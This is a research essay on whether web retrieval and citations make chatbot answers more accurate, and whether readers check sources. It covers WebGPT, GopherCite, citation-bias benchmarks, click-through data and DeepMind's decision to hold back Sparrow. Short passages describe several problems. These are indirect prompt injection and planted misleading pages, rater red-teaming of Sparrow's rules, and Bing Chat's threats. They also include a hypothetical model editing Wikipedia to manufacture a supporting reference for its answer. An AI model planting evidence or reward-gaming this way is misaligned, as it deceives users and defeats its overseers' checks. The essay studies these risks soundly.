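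By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores on Search (85.6%) and Parametric (78.9%), and GPT-5.2 had the highest score on Grounding (76.2%), according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI benchmarks.

The memory and search tests use different questions, and the team filtered them differently. For Parametric, the team kept only questions that five open models had failed to answer from memory. For Search, it dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Subtracting a model's memory score from its search score, which gives 43 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and less than one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore doesn't reliably measure the benefit of search.

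Cheng and colleagues give one comparison of answers with and without search on the same questions. While building the Search test, they gave Gemini models of the time two-step questions made from Wikipedia. These questions became about half of the test. The models answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every question in Search when it answered from memory, and it got 60.0% right with the search engine. That overstates the benefit, because the team kept only questions that this model had failed, and it would probably get some of them right on a second attempt from memory. The eight-point gain probably understates the benefit, because those older models were probably worse at searching than current ones. Searching seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the questions and on how well the model searches.

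Both figures also leave out questions about changing facts and recent news, where search should help far more than it does with the birth years of Olympic boxers. Raters removed any Search question whose answer was likely to change within five years, and Parametric has only stable or dated facts.

These scores are further evidence that whether a source supports an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Grounding score of all 15 models and the third-lowest Search score, while o3 answered three quarters of the Search questions correctly but scored only 36.2% on Grounding. A perfect match would be surprising, because Grounding tests long answers and Search tests short facts. Still, a buyer who chose a chatbot by how well it keeps to a document could end up with one of the less accurate models at search.

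Google's own models grade the answers in Search and Parametric, and a Google model ranks first in both. As a check on Parametric, the team added graders from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking did not change. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, keeps the private questions and runs the tests.

A developer's overall hallucination rate is harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% for OpenAI's newest flagship. A rate can fall because a model searches better, remembers more or declines to answer more often, so the rate alone doesn't show how much search contributed.

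### Search or citation training?

FACTS scores the final answer to a Search question and ignores any citations, so its results concern retrieval rather than citation. A model that retrieved the right page and answered correctly would get full marks even if it cited nothing.

The effect of training a model to cite is much harder to isolate. WebGPT differed from GPT-3 in having a search engine, training on human demonstrations and a step that selected the best of several answers. Nakano and colleagues didn't test a version that searched without collecting references, so any of these changes could have produced the gain on TruthfulQA.

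GopherCite's tests come closer, because Menick and colleagues also gave untrained Gopher the search results. They showed it a few examples in its prompt and used software to attach the best-matching sentences as evidence. On the ELI5 questions, raters found 42.1% of these answers supported and plausible, compared with 46.3% for a single answer from GopherCite after reinforcement learning and 66.9% for its best of 16. Training and selection together improved the evidence considerably, even when both models had search results. But these ratings measure support rather than truth. The team did measure truth on TruthfulQA, but there they compared GopherCite only with a Gopher that had no search results.

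Later work has the same gap. The DR Tulu team switched its citation reward off and found little change, but it scored the answers with rubrics and citation checks, not by independent fact-checking. None of these experiments varies only the citation training, with the search tool kept fixed, and measures whether the answers are true. A simple design would be to train two copies of a model with the same search engine and questions, reward only one for citations, and have fact-checkers grade the answers with the footnotes removed.

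Without that study, retrieval should get the credit for most of the documented gain in truthfulness. Citation training could plausibly add to the gain, since reducing the reward for unsupported sentences discourages guessing. It could also reduce the gain, as in the Red Bull case, by pushing a model towards whichever answer can be backed with a quote.

### Weak and planted sources

Retrieval can also introduce falsehoods. Despite its instructions about trustworthy references, WebGPT quoted an unreliable page and told a user that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that the system had learned to judge sources while answering ordinary questions from Reddit, and that questions inviting superstition led it to a different kind of page. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) likewise describes systems with retrieval as vulnerable to low-authority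 sources that spread misinformation. The problem is common in released products, where the audit by Seo and colleagues rated more than a quarter of cited pages unsuitable for their subject.

Someone may also plant a page to mislead the model. Developers have worked hard to prevent one version of this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to such attacks in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But a planted page can also mislead without instructions. If it falsely states, in the tone of a local history society, that the Harwick footbridge opened in 1931, a model that resists every hidden command may still repeat the date and cite the page.

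Nakano and colleagues raised the possibility that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. The team thought the risk was very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow existing links. They argued that developers should have to offer stronger proof of safety before giving more capable models access to the web.

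Deferring to authority can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that medical models reliably benefited from verified sources, while legal models struggled to tell helpful citations from misleading ones. The legal models tended to trust false information that looked authoritative, and larger models did so more. One explanation in the paper is that models read law as ordinary text, but whether a legal statement is true depends on the court, the date and whether later decisions have replaced it. A genuine quotation from an overruled judgment, for example, can support a claim that is no longer good law.

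### What a bare citation does to a model

These studies give models a source's text. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested what happens when a model sees only the citation. Their test, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is also called AuthorityBench but is unrelated to the one by Yao and colleagues. It attaches an author, a publication and a year to 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A prompt might read, "According to Hale et al. (*Journal of Civil Engineering*, 2014), the Harwick footbridge opened in 1934."

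True and false claims each appear with real and with invented citations, and every claim also appears with no citation. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct label for each claim and judged whether the tested model's response was a hallucination, which mostly means denying a true claim or accepting a false one. The table gives the error rates for the seven models on comparable samples.

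| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |

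Three of the seven models, the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, accepted more false claims when the claims came with an invented citation, but the increase was less than five points. Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini accepted fewer, with the largest drop, 14 points, in Llama. DeepSeek hardly changed.

The effect on true claims was more consistent. An invented citation made all seven models more likely to get these wrong, by 3 to 22 points. Real citations had a similar effect on six of the seven, so the models weren't simply detecting invented citations. Khurana and colleagues say every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but their own figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation.

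They interpret the result as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. For Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini, a general tendency to reject cited claims seems a better explanation. These models rejected more claims, both true and false, when a citation was added, so they made fewer errors on false claims and more on true ones. Verma's legal judges similarly rejected good citations along with bad ones when given stricter instructions. The journal's prestige seemed to make little difference, since an invented article in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in a famous journal.

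Some of that suspicion may have been reasonable. The largest effects were in general knowledge, where error rates on true claims with invented citations reached 77% to 78% for Llama and Claude Haiku. These claims came from Wikipedia, which has no academic citations, so the team took even the "real" citations from science, medicine and law. A model has reason to object when a fact about a film is attributed to a medical journal. If it questioned the attribution without endorsing the fact, the judge, which had to answer yes or no, may have counted the response as a hallucination.

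Khurana and colleagues tested citations without any source text, so their results aren't enough to conclude, as they do, that citations degrade accuracy in systems with retrieval. A chatbot that retrieves the council's page can read the text about the bridge, whereas the models in this test had only the source's name. The results are more relevant when a user pastes in a claim with a reference attached and asks whether it's true. Removing the reference may then give a better answer, especially if the reference opens the sentence, since "According to" followed by the source was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models.

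### Declining when there is no evidence

Retrieval can also improve accuracy by showing a model when it has no sources to support an answer. WebGPT's software asked for an answer only if the model had collected at least one quotation. This was a weak safeguard, because there is something to quote on the web about almost any subject. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer questions to which GPT-3, when prompted to be cautious, replied "I have no comment" about half the time.

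Current models seem to judge better when to decline a question if they can search. In FACTS, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about as often with search (16.9%) as from memory (14.0%), but when it did answer, it was right 88.2% of the time with search and only 35.5% from memory. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the memory questions and got half of its answers to the rest wrong. With search, it declined fewer than a quarter and got 87.5% of its answers right. The questions differ between the tests, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much the search results helped the models judge what they knew.

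Declining to answer also affects how models compare. Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct answers to the Search questions than Claude Opus 4.5, but also slightly more wrong ones (12% against 10%).

Models can learn to decline questions they are unsure about even when they don't cite sources. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test of facts the model answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. It answered the remaining third or so correctly. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which asks models to recall court decisions without search, found that telling models to abstain when unsure reduced the number of confidently invented answers but didn't make their citations more correct. Even the best models scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling the right cases.

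## Whether readers check the citations

Some cited answers are false, so the case for citations depends partly on readers catching the errors. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations could instead make WebGPT's answers seem authoritative and lead readers to rely on it too much, especially since people tend to accept whatever an automated system produces (automation bias). They were most concerned about questions unlike those in training, where WebGPT could make more mistakes than a person would. They suggested documenting these limits for users and called for research into other remedies.

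### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. 303 people recruited online each typed ten questions of their own into a website. GPT-4 answered each question in up to three sentences, and the participant rated the answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five. The citations were either the top Google results for the text of the answer or random ones taken from other participants' questions.

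Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. The paper's abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but they did not when participants checked them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the analysis treats about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

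A much larger experiment found that reference links increased people's trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them, and that broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people representative of US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. The questions included how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime.

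The two studies' results on bad citations may differ because those citations were easier to spot in the study by Ding and colleagues. Readers in that study could hover over a citation to see its web address, and an address taken from the answer to someone else's question would often look out of place, while an invented link can look right until someone opens it.

More trust may be justified, since many cited answers are correct. To find out whether citations cause overreliance, researchers have to measure separately how people respond to right answers and to wrong ones.

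### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 people. Each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some suggestions came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

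| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the team had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Adding links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

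So links did not cause the overreliance that Nakano and colleagues feared, at least in this experiment. But more than two thirds of participants still accepted a wrong answer that came with links, and more than three quarters accepted one that also came with an explanation, as chatbot answers usually do. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%.

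The experiment also tested links under favorable conditions. They all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often see that Theta was wrong. But a chatbot that looks for pages agreeing with its answer may link to ones that seem to support its mistake.

Theta was wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on such questions. If it had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have answered about 72% of questions correctly with explanations alone and 74% with explanations and links. Someone who accepted every answer would have got 90% right. When a chatbot is usually right, readers can lose more by rejecting its correct answers than they gain by catching its errors.

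### What happened when people clicked

Participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. They were no more likely to click when Theta was wrong than when it was right. A low click rate would do less harm if people mainly checked the answers that needed it. These were hard questions, though, and people may be better at spotting suspicious answers on subjects they know.

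When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This gap may overstate the benefit of opening links, since careful people may be more likely both to open them and to answer correctly.

People did better in a preliminary study, in which 16 participants used ChatGPT while explaining their thoughts to a researcher on a video call. They checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases where sources were available. ChatGPT had given a wrong answer in 11 of those 30 cases, and participants ended up with the right answer in seven of those 11. Being watched probably made them more diligent, and 11 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

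### How often people open sources in daily use

The best data on ordinary behavior come from Google searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes 900 US adults who let software record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

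*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same data more fully. The differences in ordinary clicks and ended sessions remained after the team adjusted for each person's habits and for the wording of the search. Wording matters because searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often questions, which might explain why people click less. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the summaries caused the differences.

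The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some summaries may have changed by then. They counted a click only if the next page the person visited was one of the first three sources cited. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the summary's source. Some people may also have checked a summary by opening an ordinary result, but people opened any page from the results in only about 9% of visits.

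Google executives don't accept studies of this kind, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The site's writer has repeatedly asked Google to release its own click data, but the company has not done so.

Figures from 2026 cover clicks in general, so they don't update the 1% figure. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* reports that the click-through rate on searches with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive. Pages cited in an Overview had a rate of about 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for uncited pages on the same results page and 3.3% for pages in searches without an Overview. These appear to be rates for individual pages, which don't show how often a reader opened at least one of the cited sources.

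The research company SparkToro studied US searches from January to April 2026 and found that click-through rates were nearly 60% lower when an AI Overview appeared, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. In Pew's data, clicks on ordinary results fell by about 47%, but the two studies used different panels and methods. SparkToro's data also leave out Google's mobile search app, as Search Engine Land notes.

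Chatbot users may behave differently from people running a quick search. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students still seldom used the references, and most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5.

| Study | Situation | What counted as checking | How often |
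|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | everyday Google searches | opening a cited source next | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | rating trust in answers to own questions | hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | judging accuracy | clicking a reference | about 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | finding the right answer | opening at least one link | 25.8% of answers with links |
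| Kim and colleagues, video calls | finding the right answer while observed | checking sources | 63.8% of cases with sources |

The rates aren't directly comparable, but people seem to check citations more often when the task requires a correct answer. Experiments that pay people to evaluate answers therefore probably overestimate how often people check them at home.

### How many errors a reader catches

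Suppose a chatbot gives N answers and a share e of them are wrong. Readers open a source for a share c of the wrong answers and, when they do, recognize the error in a share d of cases. Then

errors caught = N × e × c × d

The following calculation is illustrative, because it combines rates from different settings. If 10% of 1,000 answers are wrong, there are 100 errors to catch.

| Readers | Open a source (c) | Recognize the error (d) | Errors caught out of 100 |
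|---|---|---|---|
| Click like Pew's panel, detect like Kim's online participants | 1% | 37% | 0.4 |
| Click like Pew's panel, never miss an error | 1% | 100% | 1 |
| Click and detect like Kim's online participants | 25% | 37% | 9 |
| Click and detect like Kim's observed participants | 64% | 64% | 41 |

At a click rate of 1%, readers would miss 99 of the 100 errors even if they recognized every error whose source they opened. Readers who behaved like the online participants would catch about nine, and a developer could remove more than that by lowering the error rate from 10% to 9%. Readers would catch half of the errors if they opened a source for about 71% of the wrong answers and recognized the error 71% of the time.

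The estimate of nine is probably too high. Some participants rejected wrong answers without opening anything, so clicking doesn't account for the full 37%. If it accounts for only the 13-point gap, it adds about three caught errors. And if the cited page repeats the false claim, d is close to zero, because a reader who checks the page will find support for the error.

### Making checking easier

A quotation like GopherCite's saves readers from having to search the source, as they must with a bare link, and a highlighted passage takes them straight to the right place on the page. Easier checking could raise both c and d. Ouyang and Narechania found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people will look at evidence if it takes little effort. Seven of the nine chatbots the researchers examined in July 2025 offered some kind of preview when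 users hovered over a reference.

Kim and colleagues tested whether bare links help people detect errors and found the modest gains described above. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested retrieved passages in fact-checking. Each participant judged 20 claims, some with retrieved passages with highlighted keywords and some with a model's explanation. Kim and colleagues report that the explanations made people rely more on the model even when it was wrong, as in their own study. The 2023 study had only 16 participants per condition.

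*HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool for checking the work of web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf. The tool shows the pages behind an answer with the evidence highlighted. Participants used these pages in all 56 trials with the tool, usually as soon as they had read the answer, and rated the highlighting 4.79 out of 5. But checking was their task, and the rating measures how much they liked the highlighting, not how many errors they caught.

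Highlighting doesn't reliably make errors quicker to find. *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, reduced average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds. For incorrect answers, the time hardly changed (76 and 77 seconds).

Highlighting the facts behind an answer can make errors harder to spot. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them, so that readers could match the two by color. Participants took 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62, and were better at recognizing correct ones. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights made them more likely to accept it. These highlights pointed to the question, not an outside source, so quotations from web pages may work differently. The danger is probably similar, though, because a reader who sees that the marked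 words match may not notice an error elsewhere in the answer.

Another design colors the text by how confident the model is. Li and Aral found that this lowered trust whether the marked confidence was high or low. A useful warning would lower trust mainly in the parts marked as low confidence.

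## Why DeepMind held back Sparrow and what other labs released

Most readers don't open the sources a chatbot cites, so a company can't count on readers to catch the chatbot's errors. Before releasing it, the company has to decide how reliable the answers must be and whether the product needs citations at all. In the best-known case of a company apparently waiting for citations, DeepMind announced its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022 and never released it to the public.

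### How Sparrow worked

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers extended GopherCite's method from single questions to conversations with follow-up questions.

When Sparrow searches, it writes a query that the software sends to Google. For each result, the software takes up to 500 characters around the snippet that Google shows. One of these fragments goes into the model's input before it writes its answer, and the interface shows that fragment beside the answer. GopherCite wrote its claim first and then chose a quotation to match. Sparrow has only one fragment per answer, so it can't choose one to fit what it has written, but it can still ignore the fragment and answer from memory.

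Raters compared four possible replies at a time, two with evidence and two without. For each reply with evidence, they also judged whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, as GopherCite's raters had. DeepMind trained a preference reward model on their choices. Raters didn't want a web page in reply to "How are you?", so the model also learned when to show evidence. In a test on 631 turns, Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' judgment more than 90% of the time.

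A separate rule reward model learned to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. The team wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats, financial advice and claiming to have feelings. A rater received one rule, tried to trick the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had, and the model was trained on these judgments.

Raters agreed with each other more when they judged whether a conversation broke specific rules (0.53) than when they judged whether it was harmful in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Citations are also meant to give raters a narrower question.

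During reinforcement learning, Sparrow played both the user and the assistant. Its reward for a reply added the preference score to the average rule score, with small extra terms for valid format and brevity, and a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point. To answer a user, the full system wrote four replies without evidence and four from search fragments, then showed the reply with the highest value of

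e^r / (e^r + e^a) × (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, a is the average preference score, and each q is the estimated probability that the reply follows a particular one of the n rules. The first part of the formula is the predicted chance that raters would prefer the reply to an average one.

A well-liked reply can win even when it almost certainly breaks a rule. Suppose a reply scores one point above average, which makes the first part 0.73. If the rule model's estimated chance that the reply follows each rule is 100% for 22 rules and 10% for the last one, the second part is 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90, and the total is 0.66. An average reply with a 100% chance of following every rule gets 0.50.

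### What already worked in September 2022

Glaese and colleagues asked raters about replies to factual questions in conversations. The middle column below covers only replies with evidence, and the last column shows how often each version gave evidence when raters thought it was needed.

| Version | Supported and plausible | Gave evidence when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% | 100% |
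| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of 8 | 71% | 88% |
| Supervised training, best of 8 | 76% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% | 84% |

Sparrow, the trained model, scored ten points higher when its reply was selected from eight candidates instead of two. With eight candidates each, Sparrow beat the prompted model by seven points. That gap is about two standard errors, so the benefit of training is less certain than the benefit of selection. GopherCite's results had followed much the same pattern.

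DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the post that announced Sparrow, presents the 78% as the rate for factual questions in general. This overstates the rate because it excludes replies without evidence. Including them lowers it to about 66% (0.84 × 0.78). Some of the other 34% of replies were acceptable, such as refusals to give medical advice.

Some of the team also did a small fact-check of 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla without search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's factual replies true, compared with 44% of Chinchilla's. Including replies rated "mostly true" raised Sparrow's figure to about 80%. The comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of training, and the people asking the questions weren't trying to get false answers from the chatbot. Glaese and colleagues add that false answers are easy to find for anyone who looks for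 them.

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original prompted model. But training brought no improvement on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, and search probably contributed too. The software didn't block forums, so Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical or financial advice, and even stereotypes, and this evidence made its bad replies more persuasive.

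Reinforcement learning also made one kind of bias worse. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer is "I don't know", the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always following them. Much of the rise seems to have come from Sparrow answering more of these questions instead of declining.

### What DeepMind's researchers and its chief executive said

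When DeepMind announced Sparrow, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped supervise the project, told VentureBeat that it wasn't being released because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types" (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*). He didn't give missing citations as a reason in any of his published remarks. DeepMind's announcement described Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept, tested only in English. Glaese and colleagues wrote that its rules needed to be substantially expanded and refined before real-world use.

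The link between the delay and citations comes from an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that TIME published in January 2023. According to the article, DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow in 2023 in what Hassabis called a "private beta". TIME explained in brackets that the delay was to let DeepMind work on features based on reinforcement learning that ChatGPT lacked, "like citing its sources". It then quoted Hassabis again: "It's right to be cautious on that front."

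The reporter gives the reason for the delay in his own words. He may have been summarising what Hassabis told him, but the article doesn't include the question Hassabis was answering when he made the remark about caution. "That front" could mean citations, reinforcement learning or releasing chatbots in general.

In a second interview with Hassabis later in 2023, TIME mentioned that they had last spoken in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis also can't, then, have compared Sparrow with ChatGPT in that earlier conversation, so either DeepMind supplied the comparison afterwards or the reporter added it.

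Sparrow had been showing web passages beside its answers since at least September, though the bracketed sentence is also easy to misread as meaning that it couldn't yet cite anything. If DeepMind was working on citations that winter, it was presumably improving an existing feature.

Later reports disagreed about whether Sparrow could already cite sources. The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* (2023) said it could. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported in March that DeepMind was still developing the ability, and described TIME's possible private beta as a plan to release Sparrow more widely that year. Axios interviewed Hassabis itself, and he said developers could put mitigations in place before a release instead of fixing problems afterwards, but the sentence about citations is again the reporter's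 and not a quotation from him.

Hassabis explained his worries more fully in an interview with the Swiss newspaper NZZ, read here in machine translation (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He was discussing the rival to ChatGPT that Google and DeepMind were preparing, and did not name Sparrow. He said that false answers are harmless in a chatbot meant for entertainment but not in one that gives medical advice, and that nobody can test a learning system completely. DeepMind was still deciding what the product had to be able to do before release, and might start with a beta version. Fulterer, not Hassabis, added that the system should be able to quote its sources.

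In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, which worked on a larger model, Gemini. In the second TIME interview, Hassabis said that DeepMind had not released Sparrow as a stand-alone model but had used what it learned about making a model follow rules. He said the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1% but did not specify the test. On citations, he suggested that a system should retrieve a paper's title, abstract and venue as one unit, because a model that predicts references word by word makes them up.

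### Which explanation fits best

The best-documented reason for holding Sparrow back is that it had safety problems besides false statements. Irving named them in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release gave DeepMind a reason to explain why it was behind. The team's measurements of bias and rule-breaking support him. The abstract for *Building Safer Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, a Bayes Centre talk by Sparrow developer Rory Greig, also lists unreliability, biased and toxic output, and exploitability as serious problems for dialogue models.

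Factual errors probably also contributed to the decision to hold Sparrow back. Hassabis stressed them in his quoted remarks, and the developers rated more than a third of the factual replies they checked as less than "true". Better citations might have reduced these errors, so the reporter's explanation could be partly right.

Sparrow was also far from finished. When VentureBeat asked about business uses, Irving replied that DeepMind wasn't close to that. This explains a delay, but the merger and Gemini seem to better explain why DeepMind never released Sparrow.

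Reputational and commercial risk is a plausible reason for holding Sparrow back, but it has the weakest evidence. Axios reported that Google already had chatbot tools but waited to release them, and that some people suspected it was afraid of undermining its own search engine. Hassabis replied that the reason was responsibility, not fear. A chief executive would probably say that even if the suspicion were true, so his denial is weak evidence, but no statement from DeepMind supports the suspicion.

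DeepMind could have held Sparrow back for all these reasons. The evidence that citations delayed it is one bracketed sentence, with some support from Axios and Fulterer. Because that evidence concerns a single chatbot, it can't show that AI companies generally held products back until they could cite sources, and what other companies did suggests that they didn't.

### Google and OpenAI had the technique too

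Google's chatbot model, LaMDA, could also search before answering. According to Glaese and colleagues, it wrote a query and based its reply on the search results, and unlike Sparrow, it could use more than one fragment of text. Google still waited until February 2023 to announce Bard, a public chatbot built on LaMDA. An inability to look things up therefore can't explain Google's caution.

OpenAI made the opposite choice. It had published WebGPT in 2021, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could not search the web and answered from memory. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but incorrect answers and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

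One was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", because the reward came only from trainers' rankings of answers. WebGPT's quotations had partly remedied this.

Another was that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. The last was that imitating human-written examples can mislead a model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, which may differ from what the writer knows. Suppose a trainer knows that the Harwick footbridge opened in 1934 and writes that date in an example. A model that has never seen the date can learn from this to state dates it doesn't know. John Schulman of OpenAI later made the same argument, The Decoder reports. Retrieval would avoid this problem whenever it finds the right page.

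OpenAI left citations out even though it had people who knew how to build them. The launch post's acknowledgements include Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, and Jacob Menick, who had led the work on GopherCite at DeepMind. OpenAI didn't explain the choice in the post. Cost may have been one reason, since the best version of WebGPT browsed the web 64 times for every question.

OpenAI said it released a chatbot with known faults as part of an approach it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in stages and uses what it learns from each to improve the next. It expected users to report many problems it wasn't aware of, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. Hassabis, by contrast, wanted to reduce problems before release.

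### Two launches with references

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. Galactica could write articles with references, but it wrote the references from memory. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that some references named real authors but linked to papers that didn't exist. Silicon Republic reports that one engineer initially praised Galactica for giving sources, then found that it gave them only in encyclopedia-style articles and suspected that many were wrong or missing.

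Meta's team took the demo offline on 17 November. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and offered the models to researchers, but gave no specific reason for the shutdown. Critics had objected to racist and dangerous output as well as fabricated citations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo and not a finished product, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

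A year later, Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica, explained more candidly that the team of only eight people was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The demo was partly meant to collect scientists' questions for later training, but journalists tested it on other subjects. OpenAI sought similar information from ChatGPT's users. Taylor's team might have obtained it with less harm through a limited test with scientists.

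In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which searched the web and attached numbered links to its answers. DeepMind was reportedly delaying Sparrow to perfect a similar feature. Within weeks, Axios listed Bing's chatbot among the systems that companies had taken down or restricted after they produced false information, emotional outbursts or even threats. Citations don't stop a chatbot from making threats, which Sparrow addressed more directly with a rule against them. Citations didn't make Bing's factual answers dependable either, since the 2023 audit of four search engines, including Bing Chat, found that only about half of their sentences were fully supported by citations.

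The other companies added citations to products already in use. OpenAI gave paying users a browsing tool during 2023 and launched ChatGPT search, with links to sources, in October 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's original release. Anthropic launched web search with citations for Claude in March 2025, two years after Claude's first release. Search has since become standard. OpenAI says on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that ChatGPT's web tools are on by default for all models and let it cite sources, and that without them its answers come from training.

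### What waiting could have bought

More time could have improved Sparrow's citations somewhat. Glaese and colleagues named several weaknesses to work on. Sparrow used only one fragment per answer, often copied it word for word, and could not judge whether a source was trustworthy. They hoped that reasoning in several steps would let it combine evidence from more than one page.

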